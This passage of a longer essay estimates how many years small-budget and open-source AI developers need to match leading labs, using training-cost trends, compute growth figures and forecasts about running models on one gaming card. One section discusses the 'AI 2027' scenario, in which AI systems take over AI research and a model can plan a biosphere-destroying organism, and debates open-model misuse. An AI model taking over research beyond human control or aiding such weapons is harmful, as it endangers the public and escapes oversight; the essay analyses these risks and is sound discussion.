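The yearly fall in past training costs gives h × a without separate estimates of the two rates. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 3.8-fold fall each year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a 3.2-fold fall each year. The cost of training GPT-2 fell 2.5-fold a year over seven years, so the example's 4.2 would have been too optimistic.

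At these rates, a 100,000-fold gap takes 9 to 13 years to close. This estimate is better supported than the shorter waits in the table because it is based on costs people paid or quoted, although all three models are small by current standards.

The formula also doesn't account for changes in software. If hardware improved by 40 percent a year, a desktop would match Watson's 2,880 cores in about 2030, but a home computer surpassed Watson's accuracy in 2024 by running a different kind of program.

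### What the formula leaves out

R compares only final training runs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) notes that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Lambert's budget for a fully open model at DeepSeek V3's scale was 18 to 90 times the reported cost of DeepSeek's final run. Multiplying R by 18 to 90 adds two to three years to the eight-year example.

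Secrecy can also add to the wait. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 but almost nothing about how it made GPT-4. When developers keep new methods secret, outsiders learn of them only through leaks, people changing jobs, or someone else having the same idea. In the example, learning of every method a year late would add about nine months.

Good data may be harder to get than good methods. Ho suspects that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better training data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. A community that can't buy such data has to generate its own from other models or wait for someone to release it. The quantity of text has been less of an obstacle than some expected. Pilz and colleagues cited a forecast that high-quality text could run out by 2026, yet training runs have kept growing.

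The formula also leaves out labour. The students who rebuilt Watson had enough computing power to do better than they did, but they were missing code, and cheaper chips would not have fixed that. AI agents that write and test code may reduce the labour needed, but they also cost money.

The wait to run a finished model is much shorter, because someone else has already trained it. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. About threefold of that came from more efficient models, and the rest from cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers.

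### Why reaching an old level is not catching up

If the group with $9,000 trains a model as good as Grok 4 in 2034, xAI and its rivals will have had better models for years. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper computing and better methods. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys higher performance, so rich companies can use the same improvements as hobbyists to train better new models.

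Leading companies also increase their budgets. Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind leading language models grows fivefold a year, through both higher spending and better chips. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra computation. With a = 3, it grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year for the leaders and 1.49 × 3 = 4.5-fold for a community with a fixed budget. Better methods that everyone shares multiply both rates equally, so they don't narrow the gap. The community's disadvantage grows by a factor of 5 ÷ 1.49, or 3.4, every year.

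By the same formula, the leaders, growing 15-fold a year, took 11.51 ÷ ln 15 = 4.3 years to grow 100,000-fold. A group with $9,000 can therefore train roughly what the leaders could train in early 2021. The group needs almost eight years to achieve the increase the leaders achieved in just over four, so it falls further behind even as it progresses.

The cost of a leading training run rises 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. That growth can't go on indefinitely, because another eight years of it would raise the cost of a $900 million run to about $20 trillion. When spending levels off, the ratio between rich and poor developers will stop growing, but nothing in the formula makes it shrink.

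Growth in AI computing power showed little sign of levelling off in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40 percent of its rated speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten days.

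### When a compute gap stops mattering

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will eventually build models that perform nearly as well as the best ones, despite using far less compute. As compute grows, a model's errors in predicting text fall more and more slowly toward a minimum. The developer with the most compute gets near that minimum first, and then has little left to gain while the others are still improving.

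The same researchers and two colleagues later limited the claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the gap always closes on a measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. Without a ceiling, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is the compute. Log log C grows extremely slowly, rising by about 7 percent when compute goes from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

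Quiz accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, which limits how far ahead a company can be. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times the training compute. If a community's model gets 80 percent of questions right, a company that uses 90 × 90 = 8,100 times as much compute would halve the error rate twice, from 20 to 5 percent, and get 95 percent right. With h = 1.49 and a = 3, the community reaches 95 percent six years later, when the company can be at most five percentage points ahead.

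There is no upper limit on the length of a task that a model can finish by itself. Fogelson and colleagues compare two programmers. One gives an AI agent short jobs and wants every job done correctly. For this programmer, small models will eventually be nearly as good as large ones. The other wants to hand over ever longer jobs and will always prefer the largest model. Even for short jobs, whether a small model is good enough depends on how much an error costs. If each mistake is expensive, a company that makes a quarter as many mistakes as its rival still has an advantage when both are more than 95 percent accurate.

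Pilz and colleagues add that a small lead can matter a lot in direct competition, such as trading shares or arguing a case in court. Someone who wants a home quiz machine has no such opponent, so an older level of performance is good enough.

### Whether open models will fall behind

The hopeful view is that open-source communities will keep catching up. Methods are usually simple once someone has found them, and knowledge spreads, so these communities mainly lack computing power, which gets cheaper. jefftk's *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017) reports an extreme version of this view from a researcher at a large company, who thought progress depended almost entirely on hardware and data. The researcher said that if people in the mid-1950s had had the hardware and data of 2017, they would have reached the state of the art within ten to twenty years.

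The same researcher thought DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had arrived years early because a company put far more engineers and hardware into it than any university could. Under the formula, a large budget lets a company reach a result sooner, and others reach it later.

Cloutier and colleagues also see the gap between open and closed models as a cycle, opening with each major advance and then closing. In Interconnects, Lambert accepts that open models follow closed ones, but argues that they are always catching up because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

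In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that followers would fall further behind the leading AI companies. He argued that these companies developed nearly all important new methods, had stopped publishing them, and were building much larger computer clusters. He expected a dramatic change within a couple of years and wrote, "We should expect far more divergence ahead".

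Two years later, the divergence he forecast hasn't appeared on public tests. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months in early 2026, about the same as before. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, but even an eight-month lag is no longer than the lag in the years before his forecast. He was right about secrecy but seems to have overestimated how long it would protect a method, since several companies made their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's.

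His argument may still prove right. Epoch AI expects export controls and the difficulty of making advanced chips in China to keep the gap between American and Chinese companies from narrowing much over the next two or three years. It quotes Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, as saying the gap may be widening.

His forecast was correct from the start for models that communities train themselves. The largest training runs over the internet have used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. Open models have stayed close to closed ones because companies with large budgets release them.

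### Open models in AI scenarios

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. The post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …* criticizes the scenario for mentioning open source only once, in passing, and never mentioning open models. In the scenario, a February 2028 model can plan how to create an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models lag by one year, as the post assumes, anyone could download an equally capable model by February 2029.

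Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied in the comments. He doubted that many groups want to build biological weapons and lack only the knowledge to do so. He agreed that a minor company might release an equivalent of the scenario's February 2027 model in 2028, but he thought the leading companies' far stronger systems would by then be able to find the people misusing it and limit the damage. He wrote that during such rapid progress, a model a year behind is effectively irrelevant. He said he was not confident about this.

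His reply depends on the leaders' progress speeding up a great deal. The formula assumes that everyone has the same *a*. If a company's own AI systems discover methods that outsiders don't learn about for months, the company's *a* rises first, and the same lag in months means a much larger gap in ability. The means of making such discoveries are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year.

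It is uncertain whether progress will speed up that much. Ho thinks it probably won't, because many gains in software have depended on ever larger training runs, and gives about a 15 percent chance that methods will become 100,000 times more efficient within a year.

Even if Kokotajlo is right about the speed, the stronger systems must also be good at defense. Pilz and colleagues suggest using leading models to protect against weaker ones but warn that this may fail in biology, where a cure can be harder to find than a poison. The lag measured since then is well under a year on most tests, which strengthens the complaint. A scenario that covers several years should at least explain what happens to open models.

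### A forecast for one gaming card

Forecasts about home computers are easier to check when they specify a machine and a date. In 2010, IBM predicted that Watson would run on a small server by about 2020. It was roughly right about the hardware, though people now run a different program at home.

In mid-2026 Osman made a more precise forecast. He expects a single RTX 5090 with 32 GB of memory to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, around late 2027, and he calls this estimate conservative. He means a future, smaller model, because GLM-5.2 itself is far too big for the card. Osman is the founder and chief executive of Osmantic, which helps people and businesses run AI on their own hardware, so he has a commercial interest in such forecasts.

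He bases it partly on the "densing law", a trend researchers found in 51 open models. The number of parameters needed for a given score on five standard tests halved about every three and a half months, a 10.8-fold drop per year. The waiting-time formula works here too, with memory in place of compute and h = 1, because the card stays the same. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. By Epoch AI's estimates, an RTX 5090 can hold a model with about 40 billion, or 25 billion if the model writes long chains of reasoning. That makes R 19 to 30 and the wait 15 to 17 months.

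The forecast follows from the trend, but the trend may not apply. The tests behind the trend cover school and university subjects, reasoning and short programming tasks. They don't measure whether a model can work alone for hours. Small models have also improved much less at recalling obscure facts.

Osman also didn't say how to judge whether a model is as capable as GLM-5.2, and the outcome could depend on the test. In August, Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on the card, beat GLM-5.2's June score on the Artificial Analysis index by one point, so by that measure the forecast came true within about two months. But the Qwen model did far worse on a later version of the index. CAISI's private PortBench would be a stricter test, and a model would have to match GLM-5.2's score of 42 percent.

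An earlier forecast of his has the same weakness. In December 2025 he predicted that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would run on one RTX PRO 6000, a professional card with 96 GB of memory. He says this happened by March but names no benchmark. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests, the first open model to match Opus 4.5 was Kimi K2.6, in April, and it is far too large for that card.

If the new forecast is right, the card will still be well behind the best closed models in late 2027. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so a home computer would match a two-year-old closed model.
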